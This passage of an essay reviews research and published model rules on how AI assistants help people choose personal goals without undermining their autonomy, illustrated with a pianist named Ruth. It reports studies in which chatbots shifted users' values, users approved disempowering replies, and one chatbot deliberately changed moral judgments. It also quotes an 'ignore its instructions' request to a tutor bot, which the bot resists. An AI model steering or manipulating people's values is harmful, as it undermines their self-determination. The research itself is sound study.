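| Accept refusal | She turns down the concert for friends, and it doesn't bring the concert up again. |
| Check whether the goal feels like her own | It asks whether she would still want the goal if nobody else knew about it. |

Giving reasons has fairly good support, because reasons accounted for most of the difference in the 1988 experiments on assigned goals. Working from a draft has less direct support, since nobody in the experiment on New Year goals had a draft for the AI to improve. Asking Ruth whether the goal is her own could even backfire if the question raised a doubt she didn't have, so the assistant should probably ask only once.

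The option of no goal matters because a choice between four evenings, three and two is still only a choice among piano goals.

### What OpenAI means by autonomy

OpenAI publishes rules for how its models should behave and revises them several times a year. Several rules in the February 2025 version of its *Model Spec* (2025) bear on these behaviours. Models should ask clarifying questions, where appropriate, when an action depends on assumptions about what the user wants. They should give people the information they need to make informed decisions, which covers reasons and, on a generous reading, alternatives. They should also honour users' requests unless a rule with more authority conflicts with them, so Ruth should be able to refuse a goal and hear no more about it. None of these rules requires a model to check whether the goal feels like her own.

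In the same version, OpenAI aims to maximise "users' autonomy and ability to use and customize the tool". Autonomy here means freedom to use the product as one likes, which is different from autonomy in self-determination theory. If Ruth asks for a finished goal, respecting that freedom means writing one for her, but protecting her sense of ownership might mean asking her for a draft first. An assistant that insisted on a draft would override her wishes for the sake of her autonomy in the theory's sense, which OpenAI would probably call paternalistic.

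OpenAI's rule on unrequested help leaves a similar gap. It wants models to consider users' long-term goals but never to act on their own toward goals the user has neither stated nor implied. For example, a model can advise someone having trouble with a colleague, but it must not message the colleague. Suppose Ruth asks for help with her tax return and mentions that she misses the piano. The assistant clearly shouldn't book her a lesson. The rule seems to allow it to suggest a goal of playing again, since that is only talk, but doesn't settle whether it should.

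Developers who build products on OpenAI's models have more authority over how the models behave than users do. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer has set up an algebra tutor to give hints but not solutions. When a student tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem, the correct response is to keep guiding the student. That restriction helps the student learn, but a company with a habit-tracking app could use the same authority to make the assistant ask users for a new goal every Monday, whether or not they wanted one.

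OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a rule, added in September 2025, for agents, which act on a user's behalf as well as talk. An agent may act only within limits the user has agreed to, and the agreement must cover its subgoals as well as its actions and costs. If Ruth told an agent to get her playing again, it would need her consent before making "perform for friends" a step in the plan. Her consent can be implicit, though, so the rule's effect depends largely on what the agent thinks she has agreed to.

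In October 2025 OpenAI added a section discouraging language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. The section has the highest level of authority, so neither developers nor users can override it. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI defines emotional reliance as signs of unhealthy attachment that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. Someone could depend on an assistant for goals without any such attachment. Ruth, for example, might have plenty of friends and feel nothing for the assistant, but still ask it every January what she should want.

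### OpenAI's test of its own models

OpenAI also measures how well its models follow these rules. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) used 596 short conversations to test 225 separate points. GPT-5 Thinking scored each reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the reply passed if the middle score was 6 or 7. GPT-4o, the model from the career trial, passed 72% of the time, and GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, passed 87% of the time. Part of the improvement is because OpenAI changed some rules after it trained the older models.

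The 596 conversations cover 225 points, an average of two or three per point. If a model failed all three conversations about clarifying questions, its overall score would fall by only half a percentage point. A model could therefore score 87% with almost any level of support for autonomy. Guo and Wolfe describe the results as a low-resolution view and say the scenarios are mostly simple, everyday ones.

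### A benchmark for human agency

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours that they believe support human agency, which they define as a person's capacity to shape their future willfully by acting in their environment. For each behaviour, GPT-4.1 wrote thousands of messages from imaginary users, and the researchers kept 500 varied ones. Each model answered every message once, and OpenAI's o3 graded each answer out of 10, deducting points for each fault.

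| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for help but leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Cares about something odd, such as palindromes, more than about money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Sends a paragraph that contains one false statement | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision and promises to act on it | 39.2% |
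| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance towards an answer, but not the answer itself | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Asks the model to be, for example, a romantic partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

The test of clarifying questions is the most relevant to goals, and newer models generally did better on it. Twelve older models scored under 10%, while the three newest, GPT-5, Grok-4 and Claude 4.1 Opus, scored between 62% and 81%. One older model, an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 67%, but its score fell when the researchers added almost anything to the message, even a word limit. Developers of goal-setting apps add long instructions, so a model that scores well on the test may not do as well in an app.

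Newer models sometimes did worse than older ones. Versions of Claude 3.5 scored about 90% on maintaining social boundaries, while the Claude 4 models scored 12% to 24%. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but did worst at accepting unusual values, averaging 25%. If Ruth wanted to learn only pieces in B-flat minor, they might have been the most likely to talk her out of it. All 25 models date from 2025 or earlier, and OpenAI removed GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026, so the scores are weak evidence about assistants at the end of 2026.

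The test of important decisions is harder to interpret. Typical replies lost points because they expressed hesitation but then made a recommendation. GPT-4.1 scored 3.5%, while the averages were 18% for xAI, the maker of Grok, and 60% for Anthropic. But a recommendation can be directive without being controlling. Sturgeon and colleagues object to models making consequential decisions after a single message. Their objection is reasonable when someone asks whether to quit a job, but less clearly so when Ruth asks how many evenings to practise.

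People also disagree about what supports agency. Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people grade some of the same replies, and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between an individual and the average of the other people was only 0.32, while agreement between o3 and the human average was 0.58. o3 therefore matches the average grade better than a single hurried person does, but the average grade may still be wrong, and the researchers warn developers not to treat the scores as targets.

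### Real conversations with Claude

Measuring how often these problems arise in ordinary use requires conversations with real users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude in one week of December 2025, about 60% of them with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic. The researchers call people disempowered in a situation if their beliefs about it are false, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values.

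By this definition, following advice is not disempowering in itself. Ruth could let the assistant choose her goal without being disempowered, as long as the goal fits what she cares about.

The researchers could seldom tell a person's values from a transcript, so they mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each relevant conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. For actions, "none" includes conversations in which the AI helps clarify goals while the user stays in charge. "Moderate" covers people who regularly hand over significant decisions and keep asking what they should do. Ruth's single question would probably count as mild at most. The ratings depend on what users ask for as well as what Claude does, so they don't measure the assistant's behaviour alone.

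Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude could have given someone a distorted view of reality, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in some subjects than in others:

- about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle
- about 5% of those about health and wellness, and of those about society and culture
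- under 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all conversations

Personal goals belong mostly with the first two groups, so the overall rate probably understates the risk for people like Ruth.

When people delegated actions to Claude, it most often wrote a complete script, such as romantic messages drafted word for word with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. Some people later regretted it and made comments such as "it wasn't me", which describes a loss of ownership. Sharma and colleagues found signs that people had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. The true number is surely higher, because most people who regret sending a message don't tell the chatbot.

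Claude's ratings are less precise than they look. On a set of conversations that people also rated, more than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of the human ones. That is easy to achieve with only four levels, since a judge that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more approval than average. Developers use human preferences to train assistants. If Ruth likes a finished plan today but ignores it by February, her thumbs-up still rewards the plan, and the outcome goes unrecorded. A model that Anthropic had trained to judge which replies are helpful, honest and harmless also sometimes rated the more disempowering reply higher. The researchers accept that people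 may simply like to hand over decisions, but a click made within minutes can't show whether a plan suits someone or merely saves them effort.

### Advice for simulated people in distress

Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo (2026), in *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen*, measured autonomy support using self-determination theory. GPT-4.1 played seven people who had just learned that a relative had dementia. The seven differed in characteristics such as personality, how they coped with stress and how readily they resisted pressure. Each talked to four AI advisers. GPT-5.4 then read the 28 conversations, filled in a questionnaire about the person's psychological needs, and counted the advisers' faults, such as proposing solutions before exploring the situation.

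| Adviser | Autonomy support (1 to 7) | Autonomy frustration (1 to 7) | Adviser's words per word from the person | Early solutions per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4.90 | 1.10 | 1.84 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.90 | 1.29 | 1.88 | 0.71 |
| Mistral Medium | 3.76 | 2.10 | 3.26 | 4.29 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.29 | 1.05 | 1.79 | 0.71 |

Three of the advisers scored moderately well on autonomy support, and Mistral Medium scored below the midpoint of 4. Fonseca and colleagues emphasise that all four talked more than they listened and offered solutions too early. All four did write long replies, averaging 276 to 587 words, to people in no state to absorb that much, but only Mistral Medium frequently offered early solutions. The others did so about once per conversation or less.

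GPT-4.1's results show how much the choice of measure matters. It scored 3.5% for deferring important decisions in HumanAgencyBench, near the bottom, but 4.90 out of 7 for autonomy support here. The very different tasks may partly explain this, but a model can also recommend a decision without pressing anyone to accept it.

A long reply is less of a problem for someone who has asked for a goal than for someone in shock, but its length still affects who does the thinking. If Ruth types 50 words about her year and gets 300 back, most of the ideas on the screen are the assistant's.

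### What simulated users and AI judges miss

Fonseca and colleagues checked whether their simulated people, played by GPT-4.1, stayed in character. Four models that had not been given the personality profiles estimated each trait from the conversations, and their estimates correlated well with the profiles (*r* = 0.78). The correlation was 0.41 when GPT-4.1's instructions included no profile, so some of the match came from the scenario alone. These results show that GPT-4.1 can play a part consistently, but not that a real carer with the same traits would respond the same way.

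The larger problem is that autonomy is a feeling, and the questionnaire is meant for the person who had the experience. Here, one language model filled it in for a character played by another, so the answers are informed guesses about how someone might have felt. The simulated Ruth also has no piano to practice in the evenings, so she can't lose interest in it later. Simulations can show whether an assistant asks, explains and accepts a refusal, but finding out whether this protects anyone's motivation requires studying real people for several weeks.

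One judge is also less reliable than several. When Fonseca and colleagues had four models estimate how readily people resist pressure, reliability was 0.49 for a single model and 0.79 for the four together. Yet they used only GPT-5.4 to rate the advisers. One of the advisers comes from the same company as GPT-5.4, although GPT-5.4 didn't rank it first. With only seven simulated people, the study could also miss real differences. It detected no difference between advisers in how much better the simulated people felt at the end, even between Mistral Medium and the rest.

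### Choosing the reply that presses least

Instead of telling a model to respect autonomy, a developer can have it write several replies and send the best. Manir and Oates (2026), in *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents*, did this with a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The method has four steps:

1. A small network reads notes on the user's goals, boundaries and stress, along with the conversation so far. It produces a "care signal" between 0 and 1 that estimates how vulnerable the user is.
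2. The language model writes five candidate replies. For one of them, a higher care signal makes the choice of words more cautious and predictable.
3. Four other small models score each candidate for autonomy support, the risk of dependency, the risk of coercion, and supportiveness.
4. The system combines the scores and sends the candidate with the highest total, subject to a limit on risk.

The total, which Manir and Oates call utility, is

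utility = 1.00 × autonomy − 1.00 × dependency − 1.25 × coercion + 0.35 × supportiveness

With the weights the researchers chose, a reply that gains one point for autonomy can lose almost three for supportiveness (1 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 2.9) and still score higher overall. When someone wants help with a goal, this could favour a reply that respects their autonomy but doesn't help them much.

To test the method, Manir and Oates built 2,000 artificial conversations around problems such as constant requests for reassurance, overprotection, and pressure through fear or guilt. On the 200 conversations they held back from training, average utility was 0.41 with the method, compared with 0.16 for the same model after ordinary training on example replies. The table shows where the gain came from.

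| Score | Ordinary training | Full method | Effect on utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 3.791 | 3.811 | +0.020 |
| Dependency | 2.327 | 2.301 | +0.026 |
| Coercion | 2.053 | 1.891 | +0.203 |
| Supportiveness | 3.615 | 3.615 | 0 |

About four fifths of the gain came from less coercion, and autonomy support hardly changed. The method made replies less pushy, which may be worthwhile in itself, but there is little sign that it made the model better at asking, explaining or offering a choice.

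Even this gain is uncertain, because the models that picked the replies also graded them. Choosing the highest of five scores raises the average score even if the scores mean very little. The contribution of the care signal is doubtful too. Utility fell to 0.03 without it, although the system had chosen the care-conditioned reply in only 17% of cases. Those replies would need to have beaten the next best by more than two points each time to explain a drop that large, so something else probably changed.

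Manir and Oates also trained the model directly on pairs of replies to prefer the one with higher utility. This achieved about 70% of the gain and would take less computation, because the model doesn't have to write five replies every time. One person compared the full method with ordinary training on 24 conversations and preferred the full method in 14. Choosing at random would favor the full method at least that often over a quarter of the time.

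## When direct advice serves the user better

An assistant that ranks its replies mainly by how well they protect autonomy may not give Ruth the goal she asked for. Sometimes she would be better off with a plain answer, even if it left less of the thinking to her.

### The case for a plain answer

Many people who ask what to aim for want someone to tell them. The study of 68,000 prompts found that people increasingly treat language models as authorities on personal questions. Someone who wants a suggestion has reason to be annoyed if they get a question about their values instead.

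Novices have a stronger reason to want an answer. A person who has never exercised doesn't know whether ten minutes a day is too little or an hour is too much, so an assistant that asks how much they think they should do is asking for knowledge they lack. The least active users of the Dutch step-counting app gained only when the software set their target.

Asking questions also takes time. People talked to the career coach Leon for 22 minutes on average, which is reasonable for planning a career but far too long for deciding how often to stretch.

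Withholding a view can also be evasive. Suppose the assistant has good grounds for thinking that four short sessions would help Ruth more than one long one. If it only asks what she thinks would work, she has to guess at something it could have told her. Withholding its view could also be paternalistic, since she clearly asked for a goal. Questions aren't always gentler than advice, either. In the career trial, for example, GPT-4o repeatedly demanded a decision.

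These are arguments for answering people, not for ordering them about. Research on teaching makes that distinction more precise.

### Structure and control

*Engaging Students in Learning Activities* (Jang, Reeve and Deci, 2010) defines structure as the amount and clarity of the information that teachers give about what they expect and how students can achieve it. Its opposite is chaos, in which a teacher asks for results without explaining how to get them. Control is on a separate scale, opposite autonomy support, so a teacher or an assistant can be high or low on either scale regardless of the other.

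| | Controlling | Autonomy-supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Little structure | "You should be playing far more than this." | "Play whatever you like, whenever you like." |
| Much structure | "You must practise the middle section for ten minutes on four evenings a week." | "Ten minutes on the middle section would help most, because that's where you get stuck. Four evenings would be plenty, but change that if it doesn't suit you." |

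The first reply in the table puts pressure on Ruth without telling her anything useful. A developer who tries to make an assistant less controlling by making it vaguer could end up with replies like that one.

Jang and colleagues sent trained observers into 133 classrooms at nine American high schools to see how structure and autonomy support go together in practice. The observers rated each teacher on both from 1 to 7, and also rated how engaged the students seemed. Teachers who gave more structure also tended to give more autonomy support (*r* = 0.60), the opposite of what we would expect if structure left less room for autonomy. The third of teachers who gave the most structure averaged 5.42 for autonomy support, compared with 3.81 for the third who gave the least.

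Structure and autonomy support each predicted how engaged students looked, even after the researchers accounted for the other. But the same observers rated the teacher and the class on one sheet, so a lesson that seemed good overall may have received high marks for everything. In 84 of the classes, students also rated their own attention, effort and enjoyment. Autonomy support predicted these ratings, but structure did not predict them independently. The study is therefore better evidence that structure is compatible with autonomy than that structure adds to how engaged students feel.

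Later research supports structure somewhat more strongly. Patzak and Zhang (2025), in *Blending Teacher Autonomy Support and Provision of Structure in the Classroom*, pooled 94 studies and found an average correlation of 0.53 between autonomy support and structure. Each also had a correlation of about 0.3 with students' autonomous motivation, but that correlation fell to about 0.15 after accounting for the other. Part of the overlap comes from definitions, because some researchers count giving reasons as autonomy support and others count it as structure. An assistant can give reasons under either definition.

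Those studies are mostly correlational, but Cheon, Reeve and Vansteenkiste (2020), in *When teachers learn how to provide classroom structure in an autonomy-supportive way*, ran experiments that randomly assigned physical education teachers to a training programme or to teach as usual. In one example from the training, students must use respectful language. The teacher keeps this rule mandatory but asks whether insults bother the students, explains that respect makes the class safer, admits that few of their classmates currently speak this way, and suggests a phrase they might try. Students of the trained teachers became more engaged, developed more skill and had stronger intentions to exercise in future. But the programme taught autonomy support and structure together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

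Jang and colleagues mention a possible exception. Little structure may work best when people are already strongly motivated and have interesting things to do. This fits Ruth well in December, when she was playing for pleasure and nothing was going wrong. A clear plan could help her learn three pieces, but if she only wants to enjoy the piano, "play whatever you like" may be better advice.

### Asking before advising

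Counsellors have a similar problem when they think they know what a client should do. In motivational interviewing, a method psychologists William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed, the counsellor tries to draw out the client's own reasons for change instead of arguing for it. Counsellors can still give advice, but they normally ask permission first unless the client has requested it. They find out what the client already knows, offer the information, and then ask what the client makes of it.

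By this standard, Ruth gave permission when she asked for a goal. If the assistant then asked whether she would like a suggestion, it would only waste her time. Permission matters more when an assistant proposes goals unasked. If she mentioned missing the piano while getting help with her tax return, the assistant could ask whether she wanted an idea for getting back to it, and drop the subject if she said no. Asking for a piano goal also doesn't give the assistant permission to advise her about her sleep.

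Some researchers have tried to build chatbots like this. Radboud University describes Başar's work on a chatbot for conversations about topics such as quitting smoking. The chatbot asks questions that help people explore their own motivation, and it follows expert strategies rather than improvising. But smoking differs from most personal goals because the counsellor already knows which outcome would be healthier. Gently leading a smoker towards quitting therefore has an obvious justification that leading Ruth towards a concert lacks.

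Motivational interviewing also combines permission with open questions and careful listening. A trial of the whole method can't show how much difference permission makes.

### One request, three replies

Suppose someone types "What should my fitness goal be?" and nothing else. An assistant could answer in any of these ways.

| Style | Reply |
|---|---|
| Command | "Run for 30 minutes three times a week, starting on Monday." |
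| String of questions | "What kinds of exercise do you enjoy? How active are you now? How much time do you have? What would success look like for you?" |
| Recommendation | "If you're new to exercise, I'd start with a 20-minute brisk walk on three days a week. That is short enough to fit into most weeks, and you can add to it once it feels easy. If you already train, have an injury or want something different, tell me and I'll change it." |

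A beginner could act on the command, but 30 minutes of running may be too hard. In Mossholder's experiment, the loss of interest seemed greatest among people who failed to reach their assigned goal. The beginner could easily answer the question about how active they are, but might have no idea what success would look like. The recommendation suits them best because it gives them somewhere to start and a reason they can check against their own week.

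A runner with ten years of marathon experience would find the command useless. The recommendation isn't much better, because it explains things they already know. Jang and colleagues regard repeating guidance that people already understand as controlling and intrusive, not as extra structure. Still, the runner can correct the assistant in one sentence, which takes less effort than answering four questions. One question about their current training would be better than any of the three replies. If the assistant already knows their training history, it should skip the question and give specific advice.

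An undecided user may not want a fitness goal at all. Perhaps a doctor or a partner raised the subject. The command doesn't address their doubts, and even the recommendation offers only a different goal. The assistant should add that they can leave the matter for now. The string of questions suits this person best, as long as the assistant asks fewer of them and accepts "I don't know" as an answer.

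It is hard to tell from a request whether someone has committed to a goal or is still hesitant. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign describes an early test in which Michelle Bak and Jessie Chin gave 25 health scenarios to ChatGPT, Google Bard and Llama 2. The models gave suitable information to people who had already committed to a goal, but failed to recognise people who were hesitant. Chin attributed this to the two groups often wording their requests in much the same way. Those models are now long out of date, but even a better model can't detect hesitation that isn't in the message, so it has to ask or make its assumption easy to correct.

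These assessments are predictions from research on other tasks. Researchers could test them by randomly assigning the three replies to people with different levels of experience, then measuring a few months later how active they are and how much they enjoy it.

### How much better an AI's goal would have to be

People may act less on an AI-written goal and still benefit more if the goal is better. The New Year experiment by Chi and colleagues gives enough figures for a rough break-even calculation, though the result only illustrates the tradeoff and doesn't estimate what happens when real users ask for goals.

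After two weeks, people who wrote their own three goals had acted on an average of 1.95 of them, while people given three AI-written goals had acted on an average of 1.43. If every goal acted on is equally valuable, the people who wrote their own benefited more. For the two groups to benefit equally, each AI-written goal acted on would have to be about 36% more valuable than each self-written one (1.95 ÷ 1.43 ≈ 1.36).

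Sampling error alone could put that figure anywhere from roughly 20% to 55%. The assumptions matter even more, as the table shows. Each row changes one assumption and keeps the others fixed. The numbers are invented.

| Changed assumption | Extra value needed per AI-written goal |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Without any goals, people would have done 0.5 of these things anyway | 56% |
| People carry on with 60% of the self-written goals they start, but only 50% of the AI-written ones | 64% |
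| Writing goals takes effort worth a fifth of one goal acted on | 22% |
| Letting people edit the AI's goals closes half the gap in action | 15% |
| A quarter of people give up when asked to write their own goals, and then do nothing | 2% |

For instance, if people would have done 0.5 of the things anyway, only the remaining 1.45 and 0.93 are benefits of having the goals, a ratio of about 1.56.

The last row matters most because Chi and colleagues paid people to take part, whereas ordinary users can close the window when an assistant asks them for a draft. If about 27% of them did so and then did nothing, the advantage of self-written goals would vanish. Dropout that high is plausible. In the Leon trial, about 30% of the people with the compulsory questionnaire failed to finish the first session, assuming the groups started out equal in size. A short request for a draft would probably drive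 away far fewer people than that.

Whether an AI's goal could be worth 36% more than a person's own depends on the person and the activity. Chi and colleagues had human raters judge 90 of the goals by the SMART criteria, and the raters gave the AI's goals 4.29 out of 5 and people's own goals 3.06. That 40% difference measures the goals' form, not how much good they would do. For a beginner who planned to run ten kilometres every day, a replacement plan that doesn't injure them could easily be worth more than 36% extra. An assistant has less room to improve on Ruth's own idea, because she knows much more than it does about what she enjoys at the piano.

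The sum also counts only how many goals a person acts on. If the point of playing is to enjoy it, acting on two goals may be worth more than acting on three when the person enjoys only the two.

### Questions can steer people too

So far, the case for asking questions has relied on the assumption that questions don't change people's values. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested a version of that assumption with 200 American adults. Each participant wrote advice on three real dilemmas that people had posted online. In one, someone had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner wanted to live.

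Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers told each model to act as a "thinking partner" that never recommended anything or argued for any value. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations already in the dilemma. After writing each piece of advice, everyone rated from 1 to 6 how much they resembled people with various values.

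Rahman and colleagues then subtracted people's average rating for social values, such as tradition and caring for others, from their average for personal values, such as independence and achievement. People who talked to an AI shifted towards personal values compared with those who only read, by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini (*d* = 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37). Most of the shift came from giving more weight to achievement and status, not from caring less about others. The difference between the groups had disappeared by the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI.

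People's opinions of the chatbot did not reliably predict how far their values shifted, so a developer who asked users whether an assistant had been helpful and trustworthy would probably miss this kind of influence. People wrote every sentence of their advice themselves, but they had picked up words and ideas from the conversation. Their advice resembled their own chatbot's messages more closely than messages from someone else's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma.

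Still, the experiment doesn't establish that the models' questions or emphasis caused the shift. Discussing the dilemma took about 3.7 minutes longer than reading the text, and the extra thinking might have had the same effect without an AI. The researchers also didn't score which option people recommended, so the change in values may not have changed anyone's advice. Finally, the dilemmas belonged to strangers. Ruth might hold more firmly to her values when deciding about her own evenings, or she might talk for longer and shift further.

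Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which a chatbot that tried to change people's moral judgments in five-minute chats succeeded, and the change lasted two weeks. Neutral chats had no such effect. If the two sets of results are comparable, asking open-ended questions influences people less, and for less time, than deliberately persuading them. But even a brief influence could matter if Ruth picks her goal for the whole spring during the conversation.

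A recommendation at least makes the assistant's influence visible. If the assistant proposes a concert for friends, Ruth can see where the idea came from and ask why. If it instead keeps asking what she would like to achieve, she may propose the concert herself and feel the idea was entirely her own. She would report high ownership and might well be more likely to practise, but her sense of ownership would rest partly on overlooking the assistant's influence.

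### Whether people should get the answers they prefer

When people want ready-made goals, an assistant that insists on helping them write their own seems paternalistic. The simplest solution is to give them what they ask for. Adults can judge how much effort a decision deserves, and few people think less of someone who follows a training plan from a book.

However, what people prefer when they ask is a poor guide to what will help them later. In the study of Claude conversations, users approved more of conversations with greater potential to disempower them. Companies also have a reason to favour whatever brings people back. Alberts argues in *Designing to Minimise Rather than Maximise Dependence on Behaviour Change Technologies* that tools for changing behaviour typically aim to maximise engagement, when they should help people keep up the behaviour after they stop using the tool. An assistant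 that gave Ruth a new goal every January could be popular for years without helping her learn to choose one.

The preference may also depend on a mistaken prediction. Ruth might ask for a finished goal because she expects to follow it, but people in the New Year experiment were less likely to act on goals that an AI had written. The least paternalistic response is to tell her so. The assistant could suggest a goal and add that people often stick better to goals they have put in their own words, so she may want to rewrite it. She can then decide with better information, without having to write a draft first.

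Philosophical accounts of autonomy help explain why this is acceptable. According to the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, people are autonomous if they can reflect on their desires and either endorse them or try to change them, and if manipulation or deception hasn't distorted that reflection. By that account, Ruth can autonomously pursue a goal that came from an AI if the assistant was honest with her, and if she can examine the goal and would still accept it afterwards. A chatbot could therefore give very direct advice and still support autonomy, as long as it gave its real reasons and accepted a refusal.

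A good assistant has to meet both Dworkin's standard and the one in self-determination theory, which is mainly about whether people experience their actions as their own. An assistant can meet one without meeting the other. Ruth could feel entirely free while an assistant's questions quietly steered her towards performing, and she could feel pushed by advice that was honest and easy to refuse. An assistant that aimed only at the feeling of autonomy would have a reason to hide its influence, while one that aimed only at Dworkin's kind might be completely honest and still leave her with a goal that she never acts on.

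Dworkin's account also allows for conflicts among a person's own preferences. When she is tired, Ruth may want someone to tell her what to do, while also wanting to be a person who decides for herself. The assistant can't settle that conflict, but it can ask her once whether she generally prefers suggestions or help working out her own ideas, and remember her answer. If she chose help with her own ideas but one evening just wants a suggestion, the assistant should give her one.
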